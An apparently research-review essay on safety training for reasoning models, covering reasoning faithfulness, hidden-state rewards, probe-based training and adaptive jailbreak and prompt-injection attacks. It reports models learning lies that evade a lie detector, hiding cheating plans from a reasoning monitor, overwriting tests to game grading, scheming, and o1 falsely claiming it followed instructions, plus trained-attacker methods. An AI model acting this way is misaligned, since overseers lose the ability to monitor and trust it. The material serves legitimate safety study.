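Training on written reasoning makes sense only if the reasoning influences the answer. Judging the reasoning by its content also requires it to be faithful, meaning that it includes the considerations that led to the answer. Reasoning can influence the answer and still omit the deciding consideration.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments with fixed traces, among others, are good evidence that a model's written reasoning influences its answer, but training can weaken that influence. The models that Shah and colleagues trained with ACT almost always refused, even when their reasoning was replaced with a trace that ended in a decision to comply. A label on such a model's reasoning text would be little help in predicting its answer.

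Faithfulness is harder to establish. Zhou and colleagues often found that the safety of the reasoning didn't match the safety of the answer, so a trace that looks safe doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Miao and colleagues also found that safety considerations in the reasoning don't always lead to safe answers, which was one reason they added a separate analysis. Some answers were still unsafe after that analysis, and the DPO stage is largely meant to fix this.

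BlueDot says a trace can mislead if the model writes it to justify an answer after the fact, or encodes its reasoning in a form that people can't interpret. It also cites a finding by Anthropic that traces generally become less faithful as models become more capable. Step 3 of deliberative alignment may therefore select traces that cite the right rule even when the rule didn't affect the answer.

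Halstead and Westover ran a small experiment on a related problem, whether a model's answer describes its reasoning truthfully. They asked o1 and o1-preview to work out by hand what a short factoring program would print, without skipping steps, and then to say whether they had followed the instructions. Across five versions of the prompt, o1-preview falsely claimed to have followed them in 61 of 151 samples, and o1 in 123 of 150. According to Halstead and Westover, OpenAI had omitted the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment from o1-preview. They suggest that a reward model without access to the reasoning can't detect such false claims, so training may reward them. The result fits that explanation, but the two models may have differed in other ways, and the task did not involve jailbreaks.

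OpenAI later applied deliberative alignment to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. It also cautions that the results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and that the models may have become better at recognising tests.

To train a model to refuse jailbreaks, it may be enough that its written reasoning steps influence what follows. A method like STAIR relies only on that influence, so it would work even if a step's wording described the model's computation poorly. A method like Reasoning-to-Defend also relies on the assumption that a step its classifier labels safe contributes to a safe response. Rewarding a trace for reading well may also make it less informative about the model's computation.

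### Labels on text and labels on hidden states

Hidden-state labels often start as text labels, so they may not avoid the problem of faithfulness even though they describe the computation directly. For example, CRAFT's safety heads learned from marks that a text classifier had assigned in Reasoning-to-Defend's data, so they can inherit the classifier's mistakes and add errors of their own.

Comparing SafeKey with STAR-1 nearly isolates the effect of SafeKey's two added objectives, because both methods use the same traces. In Lee and colleagues' tests, SafeKey gave fewer harmful answers than STAR-1 on three of seven models and more on the other four. On DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful answers was 49.9% with STAR-1 and 41.7% with SafeKey, but on the 8-billion-parameter model it was 14.1% with STAR-1 and 25.1% with SafeKey. Reasoning scores were also mixed. SafeKey's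 own tests were more favourable, and the disagreement over SafePath is a reason not to rely too heavily on either set of tests. Still, these results show no consistent benefit from the hidden-state signal. Similarly, in the CRAFT experiments, IPO, which trains on written reasoning steps, nearly matched CRAFT.

Pathmanathan and Huang found better evidence that hidden states contain extra information. They hypothesized that unsafe outputs come from behavior the student had before it learned to reason about safety. For each of the eight outputs, they ran the original and the fine-tuned student on the same text and computed the cosine similarity between their hidden states at the last token. Unsafe outputs tended to have higher similarity, so they kept the output with the lowest similarity.

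The hidden-state rule, which used layer 12 for every model, lowered the attack success rate by 28% on DAN, a set of human-written jailbreaks, by 31% on WildJailbreak and by 35% on StrongREJECT. A rule based on the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the whole text, lowered it by 17% to 32%. But this rule also cut scores by 30% on grade-school mathematics and 36% on MMLU, compared with 8% and 11% for the hidden-state rule. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that averaging over every token adds noise, because only some tokens matter for safety.

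Their rule chooses between finished outputs and doesn't train the model, though the same similarity could be used as a reward in GRPO. They also don't compare it with a text classifier that reads the eight outputs and picks the safest. A classifier works on any model's text, and a person can check its verdicts, while the best layer for the hidden-state rule varied between models. The hidden-state rule needs no safety labels, but it requires the original model and a second pass through the network for each output.

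Developers may also want to move safety reasoning out of the text to save computation and keep the reasoning private. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, point out that written safety reasoning can leak harmful information and show attackers how the model decides, and they propose training the reasoning into the model's weights. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) applies a similar idea to a guard model, which classifies prompts for another model. A teacher model writes the strongest harmless reading of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, then weighs them. The guard model learns hidden representations of all three passages, so it can reach a verdict without generating them, and it reconstructs the text only when someone asks. Readers would still need evidence that the reconstructed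 text describes what produced the verdict.

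## How optimisation can spoil an internal signal

A measure often becomes less informative once someone optimises for it (Goodhart's law). In output-only training, for example, a model may learn to satisfy a text judge without becoming safer. A latent reward has an additional weakness because it scores the model's hidden states, and training changes the weights that produce those states. The model can therefore raise its score either by reasoning more safely or by representing the same reasoning differently.

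### Two ways to raise a latent reward

Let R(τ, θ) be the reward for a reasoning trace τ when the model has weights θ, and let π(τ) be the probability that the model writes that trace. Training tries to increase J, the average reward over the traces the model samples. The gradient of J with respect to the weights has two terms:

∇J = E[R(τ, θ) ∇log π(τ)] + E[∇R(τ, θ)]

The sampling term (left) makes high-scoring traces more likely, while the hidden-state term (right) changes the model's hidden states for each trace so that the same words score higher.

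Suppose a model writes a safe trace that scores 0.9 30% of the time, and an unsafe trace that scores 0.2 the other 70%. The average reward is 0.41. If the model learns to write the safe trace 80% of the time, the average rises to 0.76. The average also rises to 0.76 if the model's writing stays the same but its hidden states change so that the unsafe trace scores 0.7.

Ordinary GRPO uses only the sampling term because it treats each advantage as a constant when differentiating. Direct losses on hidden states, such as those in circuit breakers and ACT, use the hidden-state term instead.

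GRPO still changes the hidden states as a by-product, but it doesn't favour changes that raise the score of an unchanged trace. But a developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the highest latent reward would be selecting for such changes. Computing the states with a frozen copy of the original model removes the hidden-state term. Luo and colleagues define CRAFT's reward using the states of the model being trained, so its scores can drift.

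Even when the copy is frozen, the model can learn to exploit the sampling term by writing phrases that produce high-scoring states in the copy, without reasoning any more safely.

After training, running the new traces through the original model can separate changes in what the model writes from changes in how it represents the text. Suppose the average score has risen from 0.41 to 0.76, but the new traces score only 0.50 when run through the original model. Then 0.09 of the rise comes from changes in what the model writes, and 0.26 from changes in how it represents those traces. Someone still has to read the new traces to find out whether the 0.09 reflects safer reasoning.

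### What CRAFT's proposition proves

Luo and colleagues offer a proof that CRAFT's consistency reward rules out superficial safety alignment. They define such alignment using two scores: p_z, the safety score that CRAFT computes from the hidden state, and p_y, the evaluator's probability that the answer is safe. A model is superficially aligned if p_y is close to 1 and the two scores differ by at least some constant δ. The proof assumes the following.

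- The projection head and safety head are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs.
- For any model and any small enough distance ε, there is a slightly different model with the same output distribution whose final latent vector lies within ε of the original.
- GRPO converges to a local optimum of the total reward.
- The evaluator that scores the answers stays fixed.

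Proposition 5.1 concludes that, at such an optimum,

E|p_z − p_y| ≤ Cε

where C depends only on the two heads. The proof works by contradiction.

1. Suppose training has reached a local optimum where the average mismatch is greater than Cε.
2. Move to a nearby model with the same outputs. The answers are the same, so p_y and the text reward don't change.
3. The heads limit how far p_z can move, and C is large enough that p_z can't overshoot p_y. Choose a move that brings p_z closer to p_y, which increases the consistency reward.
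4. The latent semantic reward R_ls changes only a little, because the move is small. The total reward therefore rises, so the starting point wasn't a local optimum.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the assumptions. They guarantee that a model exists within a distance ε, but the original model already meets that condition. Lipschitz continuity limits how far p_z can move but doesn't guarantee that it moves. The proof also has to assume that some change in the weights moves p_z in the right direction on average across all traces. That may be plausible in a large network, but the result then looks too strong, because the assumption also covers every smaller ε and so the mismatch at an optimum would have to be zero. Measuring the mismatch after training would be an easy check, but Luo and colleagues don't report it.

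Step 4 has a gap too, because a small change in R_ls can still outweigh a small gain in consistency. Suppose an answer has p_y = 0.1 and its trace has p_z = 0.6. Lowering p_z to 0.58 raises the consistency reward by 0.02. If the same change lowers the cosine with the safe prototype by 0.03 and raises the cosine with the unsafe one by 0.03, R_ls falls by 0.06 when α and β are 1. With equal weights on the rewards, the total falls by 0.04. Halving the change halves each of these effects, so the total still falls.

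In that example the answer is harmful. In superficial alignment, p_z is too low, and moving towards the safe prototype should usually increase both rewards. The rewards conflict only if a move that is safer according to the prototypes is less safe according to the safety head. A larger weight on consistency would resolve the conflict, but too large a weight can rank a harmful answer above a safe one, as in the worked example for CRAFT.

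Even if both steps held, GRPO's gradient would not push the model towards the move. The move leaves every output probability unchanged, so ∇log π(τ) has no component in that direction for any trace. The sampling term and the gradient of the KL penalty therefore have none either. GRPO can stop at a point where the total reward would still rise if the hidden states moved. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that GRPO reaches a local optimum of the total reward, including its dependence on the hidden states.

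A deeper problem is that, if the reasoning trace counts as part of the output, the model in step 2 writes the same traces and answers as before, with the same probabilities. A trace that contains an abusive letter would still contain it, but its hidden state would now score as safe. The model would then no longer be superficially aligned by the paper's definition. The proposition concerns how closely two scores agree, and it doesn't show that the reasoning became safer.

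CRAFT's experiments are better evidence than its proof. GPT-4o judged the text of the traces, and the move in the proof would not have changed its verdicts, so the large drop in harmful traces must come from the model writing different text. The conference version adds an ablation that trains the Qwen model without the separate text reward. The model's average harm score was 0.279, lower than in either version that lacked one of the hidden-state rewards. The consistency reward still includes the evaluator's score for the answer, so the ablation doesn't test hidden states alone, but rewards based largely on hidden states did change what the model wrote.

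Luo and colleagues also plotted hidden states from a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, before and after CRAFT training. Safe and unsafe traces were more clearly separated after training. This separation is mildly reassuring, but the traces can stay well separated even if they all move to the safe side of the safety head's boundary.

### When the loss reaches the hidden states

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes a case where optimisation spoiled an internal signal. The experiments started from instruction-tuned models that had no refusal mechanism, in some cases because the researchers had erased the refusal direction. Fine-tuning used a harmfulness probe as the training signal, with a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

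When the probe stayed frozen, the models stayed useful but their answers were still largely harmful. Training had shifted the hidden states across the probe's boundary. Suppose harmful answers score +2 and harmless ones −2, and the probe flags anything above 0. Subtracting 5 from every score gives −3 and −7, so the probe flags nothing, though the gap between the groups is still 4. A direct loss on the probe's output rewards a uniform shift like this, but GRPO wouldn't, because the shift cancels out of the advantages.

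Refitting the probe during training worked much better, whether each new probe started from the previous one or from scratch. A uniform shift in the hidden states no longer helps when the probe's boundary moves with them. Harmful compliance fell substantially with a modest loss of usefulness, and a freshly fitted probe could still separate harmful from benign states at every layer. The models rarely refused outright. Instead, they interpreted harmful requests in a benign way or changed the subject, sometimes with flattery, so a test that counted only explicit refusals would underestimate how often they avoided complying.

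Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes in two ways that correspond roughly to the two terms of the gradient. They trained Gemma-3-1B, without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments. In the first experiment, the model wrote five answers to each comment, and a probe picked the least and most toxic as a pair for DPO. The probe affected only which texts the model learned from. The table compares this method with using a text classifier to pick the pairs. The probe columns give the chance that a probe ranks a toxic answer above a non-toxic one, where guessing would give 0.5. Held-out probes were not used in training, and refitted probes were fitted to the trained model's hidden states.

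| Pairs chosen by | Toxic answers | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The model gave toxic answers 23% of the time before training. Choosing training pairs with probes reduced toxicity without making it harder to detect. Surprisingly, probes lost the most accuracy when training used only the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to tell apart answers with different probe scores helps preserve the features the probe uses. Training with only the text classifier doesn't have this effect, so it may damage an internal signal by accident.

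In the second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's output to the loss, so gradients passed through the probe into the hidden states. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate to 38%, and the probe penalty lowered that only to 35%. The accuracy of the probes used in training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, while refitted probes scored at least 0.957. This looks like a mild form of the evasion found with frozen harmfulness probes.

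Both experiments used one random seed and measured each toxicity rate on 100 prompts. The standard error of an 11% rate is then about 3 percentage points, so the differences between 11%, 14% and 15% could be noise.

### Rewarding lies that a detector misses

Evasion can also come from the sampling term alone. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied a situation in which human raters prefer a lie to the truth unless a detector alerts them. The detector reads the original model's hidden states, and only while the data is being labelled, so training cannot reward a change in the hidden states that leaves the answer the same.

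Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the background facts, which leaves little room for dispute about which answers are lies.

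The experiment ran as follows.

1. Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token. By changing its threshold, they could vary the share of lies it caught from about 35% to 99.8%, at the cost of more false alarms.
2. They gave each truthful answer in the remaining data a reward of 1, each lie the detector missed a reward of 2, and each lie it caught a reward of −1.
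3. They turned the rewards into simulated preferences. A missed lie beat the truth 73% of the time. By their formula, a caught lie should beat it 12% of the time, though the paper gives 5%.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, then trained it further with either DPO or GRPO. GRPO used a reward model that had learned from the same preferences.
5. GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

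The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the model switched abruptly from honesty to deception. When the detector caught less than roughly 70% of lies, more than 85% of the model's answers were deceptive, and nearly all of them evaded the detector used in training. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. DPO therefore added little or no deception, because the original model was already deceptive on 22% of prompts, typically because outsiders were forcing it to lie, according to the background facts, or because the lie was trivial.

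The models trained with GRPO must have learned to tell lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss, because they lied heavily even when it caught well over half of the lies in the dataset. If the detector catches a share t of ordinary lies, a lie earns −t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t on average, and the truth earns 1. Lying indiscriminately therefore earns more than telling the truth only when t is below a third. Cundy and Gleave note that the detector relied partly on syntax and that adversarial wording could fool it.

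The paper attributes the difference between the algorithms to exploration. With GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and gets feedback on all of them, so it can learn which answers the reward model scores highly. With DPO, it sees one fixed pair per prompt, which makes it hard to work out why one lie was preferred and another rejected. GRPO was riskier with a better reward model. When the reward model was trained on the actual rewards rather than on preferences, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies before the language model became honest, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model. (The paper gives this threshold for the standard reward model inconsistently, with figures from 60% to 75%.) Language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

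The strength of the KL penalty also mattered for GRPO. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought deception close to zero. With a weight below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At 0.001, every answer followed the same template, beginning with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty made much less difference. The KL penalty, which developers usually use to prevent strange text, also limited how far the model could search for answers that evaded the detector. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such strong penalties are practical for frontier reasoning models, whose developers have been using weaker and weaker ones.

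The model in the table's second row evaded the detector only as far as the reward required. Most of its lies scored just under the detector's threshold, and many still scored much higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also raised more false alarms. If the reward had been a continuous score, training would have kept pushing the lies further below the threshold.

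Cundy and Gleave's experiment rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth. CRAFT's text reward penalises a harmful answer whether or not the hidden state reveals anything, so the model has less incentive to evade detection. Combining a harmfulness probe with a reward for helpfulness would create an incentive similar to the one in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, since a harmful answer that the probe missed could score higher than a refusal.

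To tell whether a penalty has worked, researchers must be able to recognise the bad behaviour without the monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* introduces three public environments for studying this, including a coding task where Qwen3-4B learns to overwrite the tests used to grade it. According to its abstract, general understanding of how to use monitors in training is limited. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses two similar environments to compare penalties for detected cheating with other remedies.

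### A probe that rewarded real corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, provide the most favourable evidence. They used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to correct its own hallucinations (false claims stated as fact). Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the probes' training data. The method works in four steps.

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
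2. When the second probe flags a claim, the program asks the model to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Separate probes score the withdrawals and corrections, using the hidden states of the frozen original model. The program multiplies this score by the original model's ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

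After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It used the reward probes to pick the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model hallucinating less in the first place. Another 13 came from successful withdrawals and corrections, and 35 from inserting these into the text, which made the model more careful afterwards. The untrained model hallucinated around 31% less when it used the same monitor and inserted its own corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model as it wrote, without any training on the latent reward.

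Prasad and colleagues checked for several kinds of evasion. The trained model could have reduced its errors by claiming less, but it made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. The reward probes were just as good at picking successful corrections from the trained model's hidden states as from the original's. Gemini judged whether the corrections were true, so the success rate didn't depend on the probes' scores. But Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels, so any systematic mistakes it made could have affected both the probes and the success rate.

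Freezing the scoring model removed the hidden-state term, and the ratings for legibility and relevance limited what the model could exploit through the sampling term. The incentives were also better than in the lie-detector study, where an undetected lie received a higher reward than the truth. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors was easier than fooling the probes in this case, but caution that more optimisation could change that.

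### Adjusting a preference reward

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested internal signals on Dolci, a realistic preference dataset. They compared its preferred and rejected answers and found many examples that taught models to comply with unsafe requests. DPO on this data made all four models they tested, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refuse fewer harmful requests.

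Their most successful remedy for this changes the reward r to

r − λs

where s measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted property and λ sets the strength. The score s can come from a probe, a steering direction or a sparse autoencoder feature. Reversing the sign encourages a property instead. Used to encourage refusals of harmful requests, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased them across the models without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Increasing λ could make models safer than they had been before DPO, while filtering out bad examples could only stop them from getting worse.

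Bhalla and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states during training. When they steered on the preferred answers to strengthen refusals, the refusal direction had less effect on the trained model. Part of this loss remained even when they recomputed the direction after training. They suggest that the model has an incentive to counteract a change forced at a particular layer, whereas an adjusted reward doesn't specify how the model should change internally. Steering on the rejected answers instead, so that the data no longer taught the model to avoid refusing, preserved the refusal direction better.

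When Bhalla and colleagues adjusted the reward with a linear probe to discourage one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as tables and emojis, often changed too. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective but had a weaker overall effect. Increasing λ brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO, but increasing it further reduced accuracy without reducing sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues think the preference data contained too few clear examples of sycophancy for the adjusted reward to reduce it further.

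### Reasons to use internal signals or leave them alone

The main argument against training on a model's reasoning is that developers may later need that reasoning to detect problems. BlueDot cites this concern to explain why OpenAI's deliberative alignment leaves the reasoning unscored. Cundy and Gleave describe a later OpenAI experiment that penalised reasoning traces showing a plan to cheat. The model then began producing traces that avoided triggering the monitor.

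This concern also applies to CRAFT, because its latent reward can influence the wording of the reasoning even though no text judge is used on the traces during training. A developer who used CRAFT would get less assurance from reading the traces than if no reward had shaped them, and its safety head would be less useful as an independent monitor.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues the opposite in an essay on "intentional design". It compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, which acts without checking its effects, and proposes using interpretability to provide feedback while the model learns. In a March 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath concede that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet, but argue that AI capabilities are advancing too quickly to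 leave any approach unexplored.

Cost may matter more than either argument. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt lie detectors for similar reasons, though they think optimising against a monitor is generally unwise. They recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, limiting exploration, applying a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and keeping other monitors out of training.

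The researchers also tested a version of their method that penalises every flagged answer without expert review. For a dataset with 60,000 lies and as many truthful answers, a detector that caught 80% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of truthful answers would save 48,600 expert reviews. In preliminary tests, the models became mostly honest when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies. Deception rose again at higher catch rates, because lowering the detector's threshold to catch more lies also flagged more truthful answers, and penalising those gave the model more information about what the detector was reacting to.

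## Results against attackers who adapt to the defence

Once a model is trained, attackers can keep searching for prompts until one gets past the whole defence. Few methods that train on hidden states, confidence or reasoning have been tested against a determined search, and the results conflict. One trained attacker got harmful answers on every request from a model defended with circuit breakers, while another, of very different strength, got none from a model given activation consistency training.

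### Standard search algorithms

Generic optimised attacks adapt to the model they target but not to the design of its defence. Besides PAIR, which they used in their main tests, Luo and colleagues tested CRAFT against two such attacks. GPTFuzzer repeatedly alters human-written jailbreak templates, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve fluent jailbreak text. Relative to the untrained models, CRAFT reduced the harmfulness of answers by 85.9% and of reasoning by 72.1%, somewhat less than the 89.6% and 82.1% in the main tests. Luo and colleagues don't state how long the searches were, or whether they searched against the trained models or reused prompts that worked on other models. Reusing prompts would make this a static test.

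Luo and colleagues describe the attacker in their threat model as white-box or grey-box, but the only abilities they list are seeing inputs and outputs and optimising prompts. White-box access normally includes much more. They acknowledge that they haven't validated CRAFT under fully adaptive attacks on its latent mechanism.

CRAFT's safety head reads hidden states only during training, so an attacker who can read them would have no monitor to evade once the model is in use. The attacker would need only to get a harmful answer, but could still use hidden states to guide the search, by checking which failed prompts came closest to working. The evaluation also lacks a simpler test, in which the attacker trains only on CRAFT's answers.

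Shen and colleagues tested SIRL, which rewards confident answers, against GCG, PAIR and random search, which makes random changes to a suffix and keeps the ones that help the attack. SIRL stopped every GCG attack on the two Llama models and 94% to 97% on the two Qwen models. DPO did slightly worse, stopping 90% to 100% of GCG attacks. SIRL stopped 89% to 100% of PAIR attacks.

Random search was harder to stop. SIRL still blocked all of it on the Llama models but only 71% to 89% on the Qwen models, which had stopped 98.7% and 99.9% of attacks in the static test. This result under random search contradicts the abstract's claim that SIRL's defence success stays at 89% or more even under adaptive attacks. For the other methods, the paper's text gives only a combined range of 16% to 100% under random search, so it's unclear whether SIRL beat DPO there. Supervised fine-tuning on written refusals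 did worst of the trained methods, stopping 46% to 70% of attacks.

Shen and colleagues call all three attacks adaptive, but none exploits anything about SIRL. They describe all three in the main text as searches against the target model, but the appendix lists only GCG and PAIR as optimised directly on each model, so the random-search prompts may have come from elsewhere. If they did, a random search run directly against the Qwen models would probably succeed more often than 11% to 29% of the time.

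Other output-only defences have also been vulnerable to GCG. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to recover from harmful openings, GCG still succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests. AdvGame trains its defender against a second model, but direct searches still succeeded against its defenders more often than fixed prompts did. OpenAI's GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than any of these searches, but the robustness results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection.

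### A trained attacker against circuit breakers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the 12 defend mainly against prompt injection. The other two, RPO and circuit breakers, defend against jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised prompt, while circuit breakers is the only one of the 12 that trains hidden states directly.

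Against circuit breakers, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker.

1. The attacker, a language model with no safety training, receives the method section of the defence's paper and writes a prompt for one harmful request.
2. The defended model answers, and the program scores the attempt.
3. The attacker sees the answer and the score and tries again, for five rounds in total. The best of the five scores counts.
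4. The program runs 32 such sessions for each request, and GRPO updates the attacker across sessions.

The attacker makes 160 attempts per request. The score combines the verdict of HarmBench's safety classifier with a measure of the probability the defended model assigns to a harmful target text. This measure can change even when the model refuses every time, so the attacker can tell which refusals came closest to compliance.

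The attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. In the original evaluation by Zou and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and 9.8% for Mistral-7B. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because a trained attacker can learn to fool an automatic judge. The attack success rate against RPO was 98%.

The attacker needed the model's answers and token probabilities, but not its gradients or hidden states. It found prompts that got past circuit breakers, which redirect the hidden states behind harmful answers. Keeping the weights private would therefore not have protected the model from this attack, although hiding the token probabilities might have slowed it down.

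Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful answers and used none of the attacks from their evaluation. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on a fixed set of attacks, and conclude that such training doesn't generalise. That conclusion doesn't quite explain why attacks succeeded against circuit breakers. The successful prompts may have produced hidden states unlike those in the training data, or the model may have reached harmful answers in another way. Comparing the hidden states from successful and failed attacks could distinguish these explanations.

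Experience with image classifiers suggests that training gives meaningful robustness only if the program optimises new attacks throughout training, and only against attacks of that kind. Latent adversarial training does this with attacks on hidden states. The 12 defences didn't include it, so its results against a trained attacker are unknown.

People were even better at prompt injection than the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants defeated every challenge. On a subset of scenarios where both could be compared, people collectively succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The contest didn't include circuit breakers or any other jailbreak defence.

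### Activation consistency training against a trained attacker

Shah and colleagues report the best result for a hidden-state method. They defended five reasoning models with either ACT, which matches a model's hidden states on disguised and plain requests, or BCT, which matches only its outputs. They then trained a separate attacker from scratch against each defended and undefended model.

Every attacker began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It wrote a prompt for a harmful request, saw the target's answer and its StrongREJECT score, and revised the prompt for up to five rounds. GRPO training rewarded the best score in each session. The attacker trained on 15 requests, with about 1,800 attempts in total, and then made 40 attempts at each of 85 new requests. A request counted as a success if at least one score was 0.5 or more. The attacker had no access to the target's probabilities, gradients or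 hidden states.

The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

| Model | Undefended | 85 held-out requests, ACT | 85 held-out requests, BCT | 15 training requests, ACT | 15 training requests, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 31 | 0 | 60 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
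| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 30 | 58 | 47 | 53 |

Over all 100 requests, the attacker's success rate on Qwen3-8B was 100% without a defence, 30% with BCT and 0% with ACT. On the held-out requests, ACT did better than BCT for four models and equally well for GPT-OSS-20B. ACT clearly failed on Gemma, where the attacker still succeeded on about a third of the requests.

Results on the training requests matter because a real attacker usually wants an answer to a particular request and can practise on it. With BCT on Phi-4-reasoning, the attacker succeeded on 10 of the 15 requests it had practised on and only about 5 of the 85 others. A test on held-out requests alone would have missed most of that weakness. With ACT, the attacker failed on all 15 training requests for four of the five models, but with so few requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on each of them runs up to 20%.

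### How strong the attacker was

Shah and colleagues trained the attacker on each target, but with far fewer resources than Nasr and colleagues gave theirs. They made three passes over 15 training requests and updated the attacker once per request, for 45 updates in all. These updates changed only small LoRA matrices. Much of the attacker's strength probably came from example jailbreaks in its prompt and from seeing its own failed attempts. They first tried training on 100 requests, which gave worse results, so they may not have found the best settings for the attacker.

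The reward can also keep the attacker from learning. If the target refuses everything, every session scores near zero, which causes the same advantage collapse that slows safety training. A result of 0% could therefore mean that no effective prompt was within reach, or that the attacker never received a useful signal. The attacker used against circuit breakers avoided this collapse because its score included the probability of a harmful text.

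Stopping an attack too early can also make a defence look robust when it isn't. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector, the attacker's scores were uniformly low at first. Midway through training, it found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a successful attack.

The attacks may also have resembled ACT's training data. The training jailbreaks came from PAIR, some from a public dataset and others from runs in which Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the prompts. The attacker was also a Qwen model, and it started with PAIR-style examples. This resemblance wouldn't explain ACT's lead over BCT, because both trained on the same pairs of prompts, but an attacker with a different style might do better against both.

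Forty attempts per request is also a small number for an automated attacker. On Qwen3-8B, ACT withstood 3,400 attempts on the held-out requests. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, all 3,400 would fail about 18% of the time, so the experiment can't rule out that success rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 2,000 attempts at one request would succeed at least once 63% of the time.

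Errors by the judge are less of a concern here. The same judge supplied the attacker's reward and the final verdict, so the attacker could earn reward for harmless answers that the judge mistook for harmful ones. Such errors would usually raise the measured success rate, but the rate on Qwen3-8B was zero.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box attacker with gradients might get past ACT. Such an attacker could target the hidden states at the tokens ACT's loss covers, of which there are only about six. Subtracting one direction per layer removed the defence from Qwen3-8B, so a prompt with a similar effect on those hidden states should remove it too. Wollschläger and colleagues had some success with this approach on a model without ACT. ACT may make such prompts harder to find, since it trains the hidden states at those tokens not to depend on how the user words a request.

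### The same defence against prompt injection

ACT did much worse against prompt injection. Shah and colleagues trained new versions of the five models to ignore instructions planted in the text they were given to process. The test used AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions, and the attacker tried to make the answer start with "Hacked". In the table, the static figures are averages over four fixed attacks. For the adaptive figures, an example counts as broken if any of eight suffixes worked.

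| Model | Adaptive, undefended | Static, ACT | Adaptive, ACT | Static, BCT | Adaptive, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.0% | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0% | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |
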